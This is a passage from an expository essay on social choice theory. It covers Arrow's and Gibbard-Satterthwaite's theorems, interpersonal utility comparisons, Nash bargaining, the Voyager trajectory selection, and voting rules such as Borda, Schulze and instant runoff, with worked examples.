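This argument does not depend on the numbers five, four and two. We can divide any decisive group of two or more people in the same way, and one of the two parts will be decisive. Starting with all eleven stakeholders and keeping the decisive part each time, we reach a single person after at most ten divisions. That person is a dictator, so a rule that meets the other four conditions cannot meet the last.

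The profile used to divide the group is Condorcet's cycle. Majority voting produces no consistent ranking from it, and any other rule designed to meet Arrow's conditions must resolve it in a way that favours some voters over others.

A rule can't avoid Arrow's theorem by declaring a tie whenever people disagree. Suppose one person ranks A over B over C and another ranks C over A over B. They agree only that A is better than B, so the rule would put A above B but tie C with both. No ranking allows this, because ties in a ranking must be transitive. Such a rule is possible if we drop that requirement, but Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions then has an oligarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is a group that gets its way when its members agree, and in which any member can block a collective preference against her own.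 If the oligarchy includes everyone, one person can block a preference that all the others share.

The political scientist William Riker concluded from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. The economist Amartya Sen took it to show that rankings contain too little information, and he proved that the impossibility remains even when each person's cardinal utilities are known, unless they can be compared between people. Others have questioned one of the theorem's conditions, usually independence.

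### Independence and the strength of preferences

Arrow left utilities out of the framework from the start, but a ranking of several actions can still contain a hint of how strongly someone feels. Independence prevents a rule from using the hint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three voters and four actions, scored here with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points:

| | First profile | Second profile |
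|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A, B, C, D | A, C, D, B |
| Voters 2 and 3 | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D |
| Borda points for A | 7 | 7 |
| Borda points for B | 8 | 6 |

In both profiles, voter 1 prefers A to B and the other two prefer B to A, so independence requires the same collective order of A and B in both. Borda's rule puts B first in one profile and A first in the other, because voter 1 has moved B from second place to last.

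If voter 1 is honest, the move is some evidence that she minds B more in the second profile, where she would rather have C or D. The evidence is rough, but without utilities there is little other evidence available. Borda's rule uses it, while any rule that meets independence has to leave it out. If voter 1 is lying, though, she has gained from the lie under Borda's rule.

Arrow defended the condition mainly with the case of a candidate who dies after the voters have handed in their lists. Surely, he wrote, we should strike out the dead candidate's name and choose among the others using only what the lists say about them. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. Arrow added an example, much like the election with 21 voters, in which the winner on points loses the lead when a candidate everyone ranks lower withdraws.

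The argument doesn't quite support the condition, which is about voters' preferences changing while the list of actions stays the same. When a candidate dies, the list gets shorter but the preferences don't change. The philosopher Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused two different requirements, though Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman later defended Arrow. Borda's rule can be applied again after the dead candidate is struck out, but the new count may rank the remaining candidates differently. So the example is a reason to want one collective ranking that stays valid as actions drop out, which is a demanding requirement for a rule that will make only one decision.

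In the second edition of his book, in 1963, Arrow gave a reason closer to Robbins's, that preferences about unavailable actions cannot be observed and so should not count. Gerry Mackie, a political theorist, replied with the example of the 2000 American presidential election. Whether voters preferred Abraham Lincoln to George W. Bush or Al Gore was irrelevant, but independence also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader when comparing Bush and Gore, even though Nader was on the ballot and opinions of him were just as observable.

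Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, goes further and blames the independence condition on an unthinking use of logical positivism, the philosophy that accepts only claims that observation can verify. He thinks this did welfare economics great harm. Mackie's example suggests a narrower criticism, that requiring observable evidence doesn't even lead to independence.

Independence also rules out some judgements that don't depend on how strongly people care. In an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. We are deciding whether to take one apple and one orange from Bob and give them to Ann. She will always say yes and he will always say no. We might want to ask whether either of them would rather have the other's basket, before or after the transfer. Their rankings contain the answer, because they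 show how each of them compares a division with one in which the baskets are swapped. But a rule that meets independence can't use this information, because the swapped divisions are not among the two actions being compared.

The best remaining argument for independence is that rules without it are easier to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it surprising that so little has been written to justify the condition, and the arguments from the dead candidate and from observation add little support. It seems reasonable to treat independence as the most negotiable of the five conditions, especially when people's strength of feeling matters and nobody can measure it directly.

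### What each rule gives up

Every rule has to break at least one of the conditions:

| Rule | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Borda count | Independence |
| Kemeny's rule | Independence |
| Majority vote on each pair | Transitive collective ranking |
| Whatever stakeholder number seven wants | No dictator |
| One fixed ranking, laid down by custom | Unanimity |

Borda's rule always produces a ranking because it gives each action a number, and numbers can always be put in order. Majority voting meets independence because the vote between X and Y depends only on how stakeholders rank those two actions, but it can produce a cycle.

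Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that overrules the fewest pairwise judgements, resolves the cycle by giving up independence, as Borda's does. With the eleven stakeholders, it puts A above C, although six of them prefer C to A. If all eleven moved B to the bottom of their lists and changed nothing else, it would put C above A. Condorcet's followers must therefore also let third actions affect how two others are ranked if they want a ranking for every profile, so their dispute with Borda's followers is not simply about independence.

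### Black's line

The remaining possibility is to stop requiring a rule to handle every profile. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting works well when the actions lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from her favourite, in either direction. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked. The line could be cost, temperature or the left-right political spectrum. People can disagree about which action is best, but they must all place the actions in the same order along the line.

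Suppose A, B and C are low, medium and high spending on a bridge. The five who rank A over B over C fit the pattern, and so do the four who rank B over C over A. The two who rank C over A over B don't fit, because they like medium spending least. They might believe that a cheap bridge is better than an ambitious one left half built. If they ranked the actions C, B, A instead, everyone's preferences would be single-peaked:

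| Stakeholders | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A (low) | B (medium) | C (high) |
| 4 | B (medium) | C (high) | A (low) |
| 2 | C (high) | B (medium) | A (low) |

B now beats A by 6 to 5 and C by 9 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 5. This removes the cycle, so the collective ranking is B, C, A.

B wins because it is the favourite of the median person, who is sixth when the eleven people are ordered by their favourite action, from low to high. If someone proposes a higher level of spending, she and the five people before her all prefer B, because moving from B to the proposal takes spending further from their favourites. If someone proposes a lower level, she and the five people after her all prefer B for the same reason. Either way, B gets at least six of the eleven votes. The same argument works for any odd number of people and any number of actions on the line, so the median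 person's favourite is always the Condorcet winner.

Single-peaked preferences also prevent cycles in the rest of the majority ranking. Suppose majorities preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Any two majorities share at least one member, so somebody prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and therefore puts Z last of the three. By the same reasoning, somebody puts X last and somebody puts Y last. But with single-peaked preferences, nobody can put last the action that lies between the other two on the line, so the cycle is impossible. In the original profile, each action was last on somebody's list, so no arrangement of A, B and C on a line could have made those preferences single-peaked.

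With an even number of people, ties can make the majority ranking inconsistent. If one person ranks C over A over B and another ranks B over C over A, then A ties with B and B ties with C, yet both people prefer C to A. Hervé Moulin's 1980 remedy is to add a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, which makes the number of voters odd.

How often people's preferences fit a line is an empirical question. Some political theorists hope that discussion makes people more likely to place the options along the same line, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by List and others (2013) which found that it sometimes does. Decisions with two independent aspects, such as how much to spend on the bridge and where to build it, are harder to fit on a single line.

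When the line exists, majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions, including independence, so it still doesn't account for how strongly people care. Medium spending wins by 6 to 5 even if it would ruin the five who want a cheap bridge and the other six would barely notice the difference.

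## 1955 to 1980: What comparing people makes possible

Anyone who objects to that result is comparing people, because the objection is that the five would lose more than the other six would gain. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that makes such comparisons hard to avoid for any group that wants to be consistent about risk.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The theorem has three premises. Each person's preferences over lotteries are consistent enough for the gamble method to give her a cardinal utility. The group's preferences over lotteries are consistent in the same way, so the group has a utility scale of its own. And whenever everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too. It follows that the group's utility W is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

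W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + a constant

If the group also prefers any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

The proof is easiest to follow with two people. Each lottery can be plotted as a point, with the first person's expected utility along one axis and the second person's along the other. Both people are indifferent between two lotteries at the same point, so by the third premise the group gives them the same value, and W depends only on the point. A coin toss between two lotteries lies halfway between their points, and by the second premise its value to the group is halfway between their values. With other odds, the point and the value shift in the same proportion. W therefore can't curve, so it must be a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities plus a constant.

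The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose two patients, Ann and Bob, need the same kidney, and the group is indifferent about which of them gets it. Harsanyi's premises then imply that tossing a coin is just as good as giving the kidney to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that if fairness matters to people, it belongs in their utilities. That reply requires counting "Ann gets the kidney after a coin toss" and "Ann gets the kidney" as different outcomes.

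Even someone who accepts all three premises doesn't know what the group should do. Of the three people choosing between X and Y, two prefer X, and the gamble method gives each person a utility of 1 for the option they prefer and 0 for the other. If everyone has a weight of 1, X wins by 2 to 1, but if the third person has a weight of 3, Y wins by 3 to 2. Both groups satisfy every premise, and so would a group that gave the third person a weight of a hundredth. Harsanyi proved that a consistent group must have exchange rates between its members' utilities, but the rates have to come from something other than the premises.

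Harsanyi accepted this. He thought people compare one another by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes, and that this works to the extent that their psychology is alike. In his second argument for adding utilities, an observer chooses between societies knowing she has an equal chance of being anyone in the one she picks. She should pick the society with the highest average utility, but to work out the average she must put everybody's life on one scale. Robbins's doubt about whether anyone could check such a scale applies to both arguments.

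Sen pointed out in the 1970s that the weighted sum also may not be utilitarian in the traditional sense, because gamble utilities need not measure well-being. If people are cautious about gambling with their own well-being, their gamble utilities might be the square roots of it, and a group that adds up those utilities would not be adding up well-being.

### Why measuring gaps isn't enough

Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility remains even with full knowledge of everyone's cardinal utilities, if those utilities can't be compared between people. The impossibility therefore doesn't come only from collecting too little information about each person, though Harsanyi's result might suggest that it does. Sen's independence condition is slightly weaker than Arrow's, since the collective order of X and Y may depend on people's utilities for X and Y, and not just on which they prefer.

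Suppose someone has a utility of 7 for X and 4 for Y. We can subtract 4 and divide by 3 without losing any information about her, which puts X at 1 and Y at 0. Someone else has 0.9 for X and 0.8 for Y. If we subtract 0.8 and multiply by 10, she also ends up with 1 and 0. A rule whose results don't change when we rescale people separately must therefore treat the two of them alike when it orders X and Y. It can use only who prefers X and who prefers Y. That information was already in the rankings, so Arrow's proof applies again.

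A gap has meaning only when we compare it with another gap. The second gap could involve a third action, but independence rules that out. It could instead belong to another person, which requires comparing people.

Relative utilitarianism, which puts everyone's worst action at 0 and best at 1 before adding, takes the first way out. Arrow attacked it with an example that Lehtinen reproduces:

| | A | B | C |
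|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0 |

B wins, but if C drops out, each voter's scale has to stretch over just A and B, and A wins by 2 to 1. A also outscores B by 2 to 1 if C stays in but the first two voters come to like it as much as A and the third as much as B. In *Welfarist Control Design*, a tutorial for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that rescaling by range invites manipulation, because people can change the order of two options by rating an irrelevant one differently.

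Lehtinen replies that if 0.9 describes how the first two voters really feel about B, removing C doesn't change those feelings. With the original numbers, B still beats A by 2.8 to 2.5. I think he is right that the example counts against stretching everyone's scale to fit the current list of actions, and not against adding up how much people care. But to keep the original numbers, we need a reason to trust them as a common scale that doesn't depend on the list of actions.

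### What each comparison permits

During the 1970s, economists worked out how much comparison a rule needs. They described each kind of information by the changes to people's numbers that leave it intact, and so must leave the result alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main cases, and the last column here gives a rule that meets Arrow's conditions in each:

| What the numbers tell us | Changes that must not affect the result | Possible rule |
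|---|---|---|
| Each person's order | Any increasing change, separately for each person | None |
| Each person's order and gaps | Stretching and shifting, separately for each person | None |
| Who is better off than whom | Any increasing change, the same for everyone | Favour the worst off |
| Whose gain is larger | The same stretch for everyone, with separate shifts | Add up utilities |
| Both of these comparisons | The same stretch and the same shift for everyone | Either of the two rules above |
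| Both, and a meaningful zero | The same stretch for everyone and no shift | Add up, with extra weight for the worse off |
| Who is above or below a fixed line | Any increasing change that keeps the line in place, separately for each person | Minimize the number below the line |

The rule in the last row resembles a count of people in poverty, and it needs a way to break ties, such as following one fixed person's preference.

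Some numbers make the differences easier to see. The gaps below are the same as in the earlier three-person example, but now the levels mean something too:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Sum | 7 | 8 |
| Level of the worst off | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots | 4.56 | 4.45 |

The third person gains the most from Y, so the sum is higher under Y. She is also the best off under either action, so a rule that favours the worst off picks X.

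Suppose we can compare people's levels but not their gaps. We can then replace every number with its square root, because that preserves the order of all six. The worst-off person under X is still better off than the worst-off people under Y, but the sum now favours X, so it depended on information we didn't have. Suppose instead that we can compare gaps but not levels. We can then subtract 5 from both of the third person's numbers, leaving her with −2 under X and 1 under Y. The sum still favours Y by one unit, but the worst-off rule now favours Y too.

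The sum of square roots is a compromise that gives more weight to gains for people who have less. Its result depends on where zero is set. If we add 10 to all six numbers, Y has the higher sum, 10.63 to 10.53.

The philosopher John Rawls is the best-known defender of giving priority to the worst off, though he applied it to people's shares of basic goods such as income and liberties rather than to their utilities. In the version he endorsed, known as leximin, if two options are equally good for the worst off, they are compared by how the second worst off fare, and so on. Leximin differs from a preference for equality. Hall and colleagues give an example with two people whose costs are 1 and 2 under one option and 3 and 3 under another. Leximin ranks the first option higher, while a standard index of inequality ranks the second higher even though it is worse for both people.

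A rule that compares only levels need not help the worst off, because a rule based only on the best-off person's level would also be unaffected by the same rescalings. Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that if a rule treats people alike and can compare only levels, it has to follow whoever is in some fixed position, such as the worst off, the best off or the median. In 1976, Peter Hammond had given a reason for choosing the worst off. Suppose only two people care whether the group picks X or Y, they disagree, and one is worse off than the other under both actions. Hammond's equity condition requires the group to pick the action that the worse-off person prefers. Together with unanimity, independence and equal treatment of people, this condition leads to leximin. But it is severe, because it applies even if the worse-off person would gain almost nothing and the other would drop almost to the same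 level.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that when only gaps are comparable between people, ranking actions by their sums is the only rule that satisfies equal treatment and unanimity. Suppose X gives two people 1 and 4, and Y gives them 3 and 2. As people count equally, we can swap the numbers under Y to get 2 and 3. Only gaps are comparable, so we can also shift each person's scale, subtracting 1 from both of the first person's numbers and 3 from both of the second's. X becomes 0 and 1, and Y becomes 1 and 0. Another swap makes them identical, so the group must be indifferent. The same steps work whenever two actions have equal sums. If X has a larger sum than Y, we can imagine a third action, slightly worse than X for everybody, whose sum equals Y's. It ties with Y, and X beats it by unanimity, so X beats Y.

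If we can compare both levels and gaps, we can again choose between the two traditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1978 theorem by Robert Deschamps and Gevers that adds two modest conditions. The person who will be best off anyway must not always get her way, and people who are indifferent among all the actions must not affect the result. The only rules left are leximin and the utilitarian sum, possibly with some other way of breaking ties. Comparing people therefore avoids Arrow's impossibility, but the choice between these rules is an old moral disagreement that further measurement will not settle.

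How plausible the comparisons are depends on what the numbers measure. Robbins's objection applies if they measure pleasure. Incomes, years of healthy life and Rawls's basic goods are much easier to compare, but they may not be what the stakeholders care about.

### Gains from a fallback

In 1950, John Nash found a way to use cardinal utilities without a common unit. He studied bargains between two people who know what outcome they will get if they fail to agree. His rule measures each person's gain over that outcome and picks the action with the largest product of gains.

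| | Person 1's gain | Person 2's gain | Sum | Product | Sum, second person × 10 | Product, second person × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 24 | 80 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 33 | 90 |
| Z | 7 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 17 | 70 |

Multiplying the second person's numbers by 10 changes the winner under the sum from Z to Y. Under the product, Y wins both times, because every product is multiplied by 10. Adding a constant to all her numbers doesn't change the products either, because the constant cancels out when we subtract the fallback's value. The product rule therefore passes the test that the plain sum fails. It avoids Sen's impossibility result by giving up independence, since the order of X and Y depends on what people think of a third outcome, the fallback.

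Using the product still means weighing one person against another, by the percentage change in each person's gain. Moving from Y to X would raise the first person's gain by a third and cut the second's by a third. The product would fall, because 4/3 times 2/3 is less than 1.

The winner depends heavily on the fallback. If the second person would be 3 units worse off without an agreement than we first assumed, her gains from X, Y and Z become 5, 6 and 4. The products are then 20, 18 and 28, so Z wins, though it is the worst of the three for her. She gets less because failing to agree would hurt her more. That may be a reasonable prediction of how people bargain, but Sen objected to treating it as a standard of justice. Workers who would otherwise starve may accept terrible wages, but their acceptance doesn't make the wages right.

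The rule is more attractive when everyone has the same simple fallback. Hall and colleagues discuss power grids that can't accept all the electricity small producers generate, so the operator must reduce some producers' output. One option is to minimize the total amount lost, however unevenly the losses fall. Another is to make the largest individual loss as small as possible. A third is to maximize the product of the amounts each producer may supply, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms, with zero output as the fallback. This third option never cuts anyone off completely, because a single zero would make the product zero. Engineers already use the same principle, called proportional fairness, to share capacity on the internet.

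### Trajectories for Voyager

In the 1970s, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tried several of these methods on a real decision, the choice of flight paths for two spacecraft that would pass the outer planets. A path that gives one instrument a good view of a moon may be useless for another. According to JPL, the Mariner Jupiter/Saturn 1977 project was renamed Voyager a few months before the spacecraft launched in August and September 1977.

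Dyer and Miles (1976) describe the procedure in *An Actual Application of Collective Choice Theory to the Selection of Trajectories*. Miles was the mission's manager for analysis and engineering. About eighty scientists worked in eleven teams, divided by specialism. The project worked with them to draw up 32 candidate pairs of trajectories, each with one path per spacecraft. Each team then ranked the pairs and gave them cardinal utilities. The analysts applied collective choice rules to these data, and the scientists used the resulting statistics and the data to select the pair they preferred.

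Collecting both rankings and utilities was a sensible precaution. If rules with different assumptions about comparing the teams favour the same pair, nobody has to settle which assumption is correct. If not, the scientists at least know that their choice depends on something they can't learn from the data. The scientists also treated the rules' results as advice, so a team could still raise an objection that its numbers didn't reflect.

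The stakeholders here were eleven teams rather than the eighty scientists in them. If the teams differed in size, a rule that weighted teams equally gave members of small teams more influence. One could defend that on the ground that each team represented a kind of science, but someone has to choose whom to treat as equals before applying any voting rule.

Bonnardeaux, Dolait and Dyer (1976) also tested Nash's rule on the same project. In *The Use of the Nash Bargaining Model in Trajectory Selection*, they applied it to the path near Titan, Saturn's largest moon. They concluded that the rule had potential for complex design problems, but the study raised doubts about using Nash's idea of fairness as a design criterion and about how to interpret randomized outcomes. Nash's theory allows bargainers to agree on a lottery, which is awkward when they must choose a single flight path.

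A more recent example, about space debris, shows that the winner can depend on the voting rule even when every team submits only a ranking. In 2021 eleven teams of experts each ranked the 50 derelict objects in low Earth orbit that worried them most. Laruelle, Silva and Deschamps (2025), in *Most-concerning derelict objects in LEO*, recounted the lists. The Borda count, which gives 50 points for first place and 1 for fiftieth, puts object 22,220 first with 371 points, ahead of object 22,566 with 368. The original study had multiplied each object's points by the number of lists it appeared on. That method puts object 22,566, the only one on all eleven lists, first. The Condorcet winner is a third object, 27,006, which four teams ranked first and three left off their lists.

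The result also depends on which teams vote. Without the second team, all three methods choose object 26,070, and without the third team they all choose 22,566. One pair of lists shared 33 objects, while another shared only five. If teams agree because they used similar methods, giving each a full vote may count the same evidence more than once.

This matters less in practice, because the same eight objects fill the top eight places under all three methods, and Laruelle and colleagues report an emerging consensus that five to ten large pieces need to be removed each year. The decision would be harder for a group that could remove only one.

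### Are equal votes a comparison?

The economist Clifford Hildreth argued in 1953 that majority voting also compares people, because it chooses between A and B by comparing the number who would gain with the number who would lose. In his view, some comparison is unavoidable, and the question is which ones we are willing to make. Critics of voting say that counting each preference once treats all preferences as equally strong.

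Some arithmetic shows that the criticism is partly right. Suppose m people prefer X to Y by an average of g units, and k people prefer Y to X by an average of h. X wins a majority vote if m is larger than k, and has the larger total if mg is larger than kh. The two methods agree if everyone's preference is equally strong, but they also agree in many other cases. With a majority of two to one, they disagree only if the minority cares more than twice as much on average. In the 6 to 5 vote on the bridge, they would disagree if the five cared more than 1.2 times as much. So someone who wants the largest total can support majority voting without believing that everyone cares equally, provided that the minority doesn't usually care a great deal more. They still have to compare how strongly people care, but much more loosely than if they assumed everyone cared equally.

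Defenders of equal votes usually don't rely on the assumption that people care equally. Nobody thinks that every citizen cares equally about every election, yet few people want to hand out votes in proportion to how much citizens care. To these defenders, anonymity is a rule about how to treat people who disagree. If a stakeholder asks why her vote counts for no more than her neighbour's, they can answer that neither has a better claim to decide, which doesn't depend on a measurement she could dispute.

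I find this convincing as an account of what equal votes mean, but it doesn't show that a vote is the right way to make every decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy usefully distinguishes voting methods from methods of social evaluation. Voters may have no reliable way to report more than a ranking, but a planner who asks which policy would be best for people often knows more than their rankings, and may be wrong to ignore it. If the town council knows that the five would lose their homes, the fairness of the vote does little to justify the result to them.

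Lehtinen rejects Hildreth's claim for a different reason, because people's votes are not the same as their feelings. In Arrow's example, the first two voters value B at 0.9. If they know that C can't win, they do best to give A the full mark and B nothing, so a ballot designed to record strengths of preference records only their first choices. Conversely, a voter is more likely to abandon her favourite for a compromise with a better chance of winning if she likes the compromise nearly as much. Strength of preference then affects the result even though the ballot doesn't record it. If the information behind a result determined what a rule compares, every rule would compare strengths of preference, which Lehtinen considers absurd. He concludes that comparisons between people concern their utilities, and that voting rules neither make nor avoid such comparisons.

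Instead, he defines the best action before looking at any rule, as the one with the highest total utility. In his simulations he generates utilities at random, applies several voting rules to them, and records how often each rule finds the best action. Nobody knows whether the assumed comparisons between people are accurate, but he thinks they favour no rule because they are the same for all of them. He also argues that the argument from observation applies to rankings too, since voters may misreport their order, and so an election doesn't reveal their true rankings any more than it reveals their utilities.

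Using the same utilities to test every rule makes the test consistent, but it may not make it neutral, since some rules could do well because of how the simulated utilities are distributed. Lehtinen reports that his results have so far held up under different comparisons of utility, which is reassuring but is evidence only about the cases he tried. He also regards it as obvious that the highest total utility is best. Rawls would disagree, as would anyone who defends equal votes as a matter of fairness. Lehtinen's method can help in choosing a rule for many future decisions, but it can't show whether the minority in a particular group really does care more.

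Arrow became less strict than he had been in 1951. Lehtinen notes that by 1978 Arrow acknowledged that it might be possible to compare people's levels of well-being. In a 2012 interview with the Center for Election Science, an American group that campaigns for different ballots, Arrow said he was inclined to think that scoring candidates in three or four classes was probably the best method.

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki had proposed a system of this kind, called majority judgment, in 2007. Each voter grades every action, and an action's collective grade is the median. If five people give it A, B, B, E and E, its grade is B. The median uses only the order of the grades, so the grades must be comparable between voters, but the gaps between grades need not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some voters are tougher graders than others, and unless a B means the same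 to all of them, an action can win because the people who like it grade generously.

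## Since 1970: Strategic rankings and the paradoxes of particular rules

A voter can also grade generously on purpose, and ranked ballots leave some room for the same trick. Among the eleven stakeholders (five rank A over B over C, four B over C over A, and two C over A over B), B wins the Borda count by a single point. The five who want A think B is second best, but B is also the only action ahead of A. Some of them might therefore put B last and pretend to prefer C:

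| A's supporters who put B last | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 13 | 8 | B |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 9 | A and B tie |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 10 | A |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 11 | A |
| 4 | 12 | 9 | 12 | A and C tie |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 13 | C |

Each false ballot moves one point from B to C. Two or three false ballots make A win, but if all five of A's supporters cast one, C, their least favorite, wins. A supporter filling in her ballot alone doesn't know how many others are casting false ones.

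If two of the five put B last, three of B's four supporters can respond by putting C first. C then wins with 13 points to A's 12 and B's 8, and B's supporters prefer C to A. The two who favour C can also gain by misreporting their rankings. B, which wins the honest count, is the action they like least, but if they both put A first, A wins with 14 points to B's 13.

This weakens the argument that ranked ballots stop people from exaggerating. A supporter of A who puts B last widens the gap between A and B on her ballot from one point to two. If there were ten actions, she could widen it from one point to nine. Each ballot still limits how much she can exaggerate, but the limit rises with the number of actions.

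Exaggeration is riskier with ranked ballots than with marks out of ten, as the last row of the table shows. Someone giving marks can cut B's mark to 0 and leave C's alone, but on a ranked ballot another action has to move up when B moves down. Rules that rely on pairwise majorities also count a ballot only once for A against B, however far apart it ranks them. A false order can still help A under those rules, for example by making B lose to C.

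### Why no rule prevents lying

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that changing the rule can't solve the problem. Their theorem is about rules that pick exactly one winner from every possible profile of rankings, without using chance, when there are at least three actions. It has two conditions:

- If everybody ranks the same action first, that action wins.
- No stakeholder can ever get an action she prefers by reporting a false ranking, whatever her true ranking is and whatever the others report. Theorists call this strategy-proofness.

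Only a dictatorship meets both. One particular person's top action always wins, so she has no reason to lie, and nobody else's ballot makes any difference.

Osborne and Rubinstein derive the theorem from Arrow's. If X wins under a rule that meets both conditions, and one person then moves Y up her ballot, the new winner must be X or Y. If it were some other action Z, she would have a reason to lie, because moving Y doesn't change her order of X and Z. If she prefers Z to X, she would gain by moving Y up when her true ranking hasn't changed. If she prefers X to Z, she would gain by submitting her old ballot when it has.

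We can now use the rule to build a collective ranking. To compare X and Y, we move both to the top of every ballot, keeping each person's order of the two, and see which wins. One of them must win, and which one depends only on who prefers X to Y. The collective ranking therefore meets Arrow's independence condition. It also meets unanimity.

The collective ranking also can't contain a cycle. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in these tests. We put all three at the top of every ballot, and one of them wins, say A. We then lower B to third place on every ballot. A must still win, because otherwise moving B back up would at some point make A the winner, although only B had moved. But A and C are now on top, so this is the test between them, which we assumed C wins. The collective ranking therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions except the last, so it has a dictator, and her favourite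 always wins under the original rule.

This proof is a better defence of the independence condition than Arrow's example of the dead candidate. A strategy-proof rule has to compare actions in a way that meets independence, so anyone who gives up independence to learn something about how strongly people care also gives them a reason to lie.

The theorem shows only that some stakeholder could gain from a lie in some profile, not how often this happens. It also has exceptions. With two actions, a rule such as "choose A unless at least seven people prefer B" is strategy-proof. Choosing the median person's favourite is also strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked. Someone who wants more spending on the bridge than the median can change the result only by claiming to want less than the median, which moves spending further from what she wants. Drawing one ballot at random and choosing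 its top action is strategy-proof too, but it would have a 2/11 probability of choosing C, which nine of the eleven stakeholders don't want.

### Near-copies

People can also influence the result by changing the list of actions. Suppose three people prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. Someone then proposes B′, a slightly worse version of B, which everybody ranks just below B:

| Stakeholders | Best | Middle | Worst |
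|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | B′ |
| 2 | B | B′ | A |

The Borda count now gives B 7 points, A 6 and B′ 2. B wins although nobody has changed her mind about A and B. The copy widens B's lead over A from one point to two on the ballots of B's supporters, but A's lead over B stays at one point on the other three ballots.

With more copies, B can win with very little support. If m people prefer A and k prefer B, then c copies of B put it ahead when k(c + 1) > m. With nine copies, 10 people can outvote 90. A's supporters can respond by adding copies of A, and the result would then depend on who is willing to write the most proposals.

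Under plurality, copies have the opposite effect because they split the vote, as in Borda's example with 21 electors. This can happen without anyone scheming, since many lists contain similar proposals, including lists of answers written by a language model.

In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed a condition called independence of clones. Actions are clones if nobody ranks any other action between them. The condition requires that adding or removing a clone not change whether one of the clones wins, or which other action wins if none of them does. The condition is much weaker than Arrow's independence, but the Borda count and Kemeny's rule both fail it. It also protects only against very close copies. If even one stakeholder in a thousand ranks A between B and B′, then B and B′ are not clones and the condition doesn't apply to them.

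Markus Schulze designed a rule that meets it, and his 2011 paper advertises this in its title. The method works as follows:

1. Hold a majority vote on each pair of actions and record the margins.
2. Look for chains of victories from one action to another, such as X beats Y and Y beats Z. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin.
3. For each pair, compare the strongest chain in one direction with the strongest chain in the other. The action with the stronger chain ranks higher.

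These comparisons never form a cycle, so some action always wins. Adding copies of an action doesn't help it, because everybody ranks B and its copy B′ on the same side of every other action, which gives them the same margins against the rest. Any chain that goes through both can skip one without becoming weaker.

A 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, illustrates the steps. Todd and Volić (2026) report in *BallotRank* that, in head-to-head comparisons, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

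| Pair | Strongest chain from first to second | Strongest chain back |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson and Resnick | 299, direct | 46, through Manigo |
| Hutchinson and Manigo | 299, through Resnick | 46, direct |
| Resnick and Manigo | 557, direct | 46, through Hutchinson |

Hutchinson has the stronger chain against each rival and wins. With three candidates, the method amounts to ignoring the smallest majority, as does Kemeny's rule, but the two can disagree when there are more candidates.

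When voters leave some candidates unranked, one majority can have a larger margin than another but fewer votes, which can't happen with complete rankings. Many voters left candidates unranked in a 2021 Minneapolis city council election, in which Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. If we go by margins, we ignore Worlobah's 15-vote victory and Arab wins. Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the Schulze winner, probably because they measured a majority by the number of votes on the winning side. In the ballot counts given by Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, 4,056 voters preferred Worlobah to Arab, but only 3,708 preferred Gordon to Worlobah. Gordon's victory is the weakest of the three by that measure, so we ignore it and Worlobah wins. McCune (2021),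 in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, thought that all three candidates had a legitimate claim to the seat.

### Instant runoff and the Alaska election

Minneapolis and Oakland chose their winners by instant-runoff voting, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting. If no candidate has a majority of first places, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. This repeats until someone has a majority of the ballots still being counted. A ballot stops counting once every candidate ranked on it has been eliminated.

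McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, give an example with 19 voters:

| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 8 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

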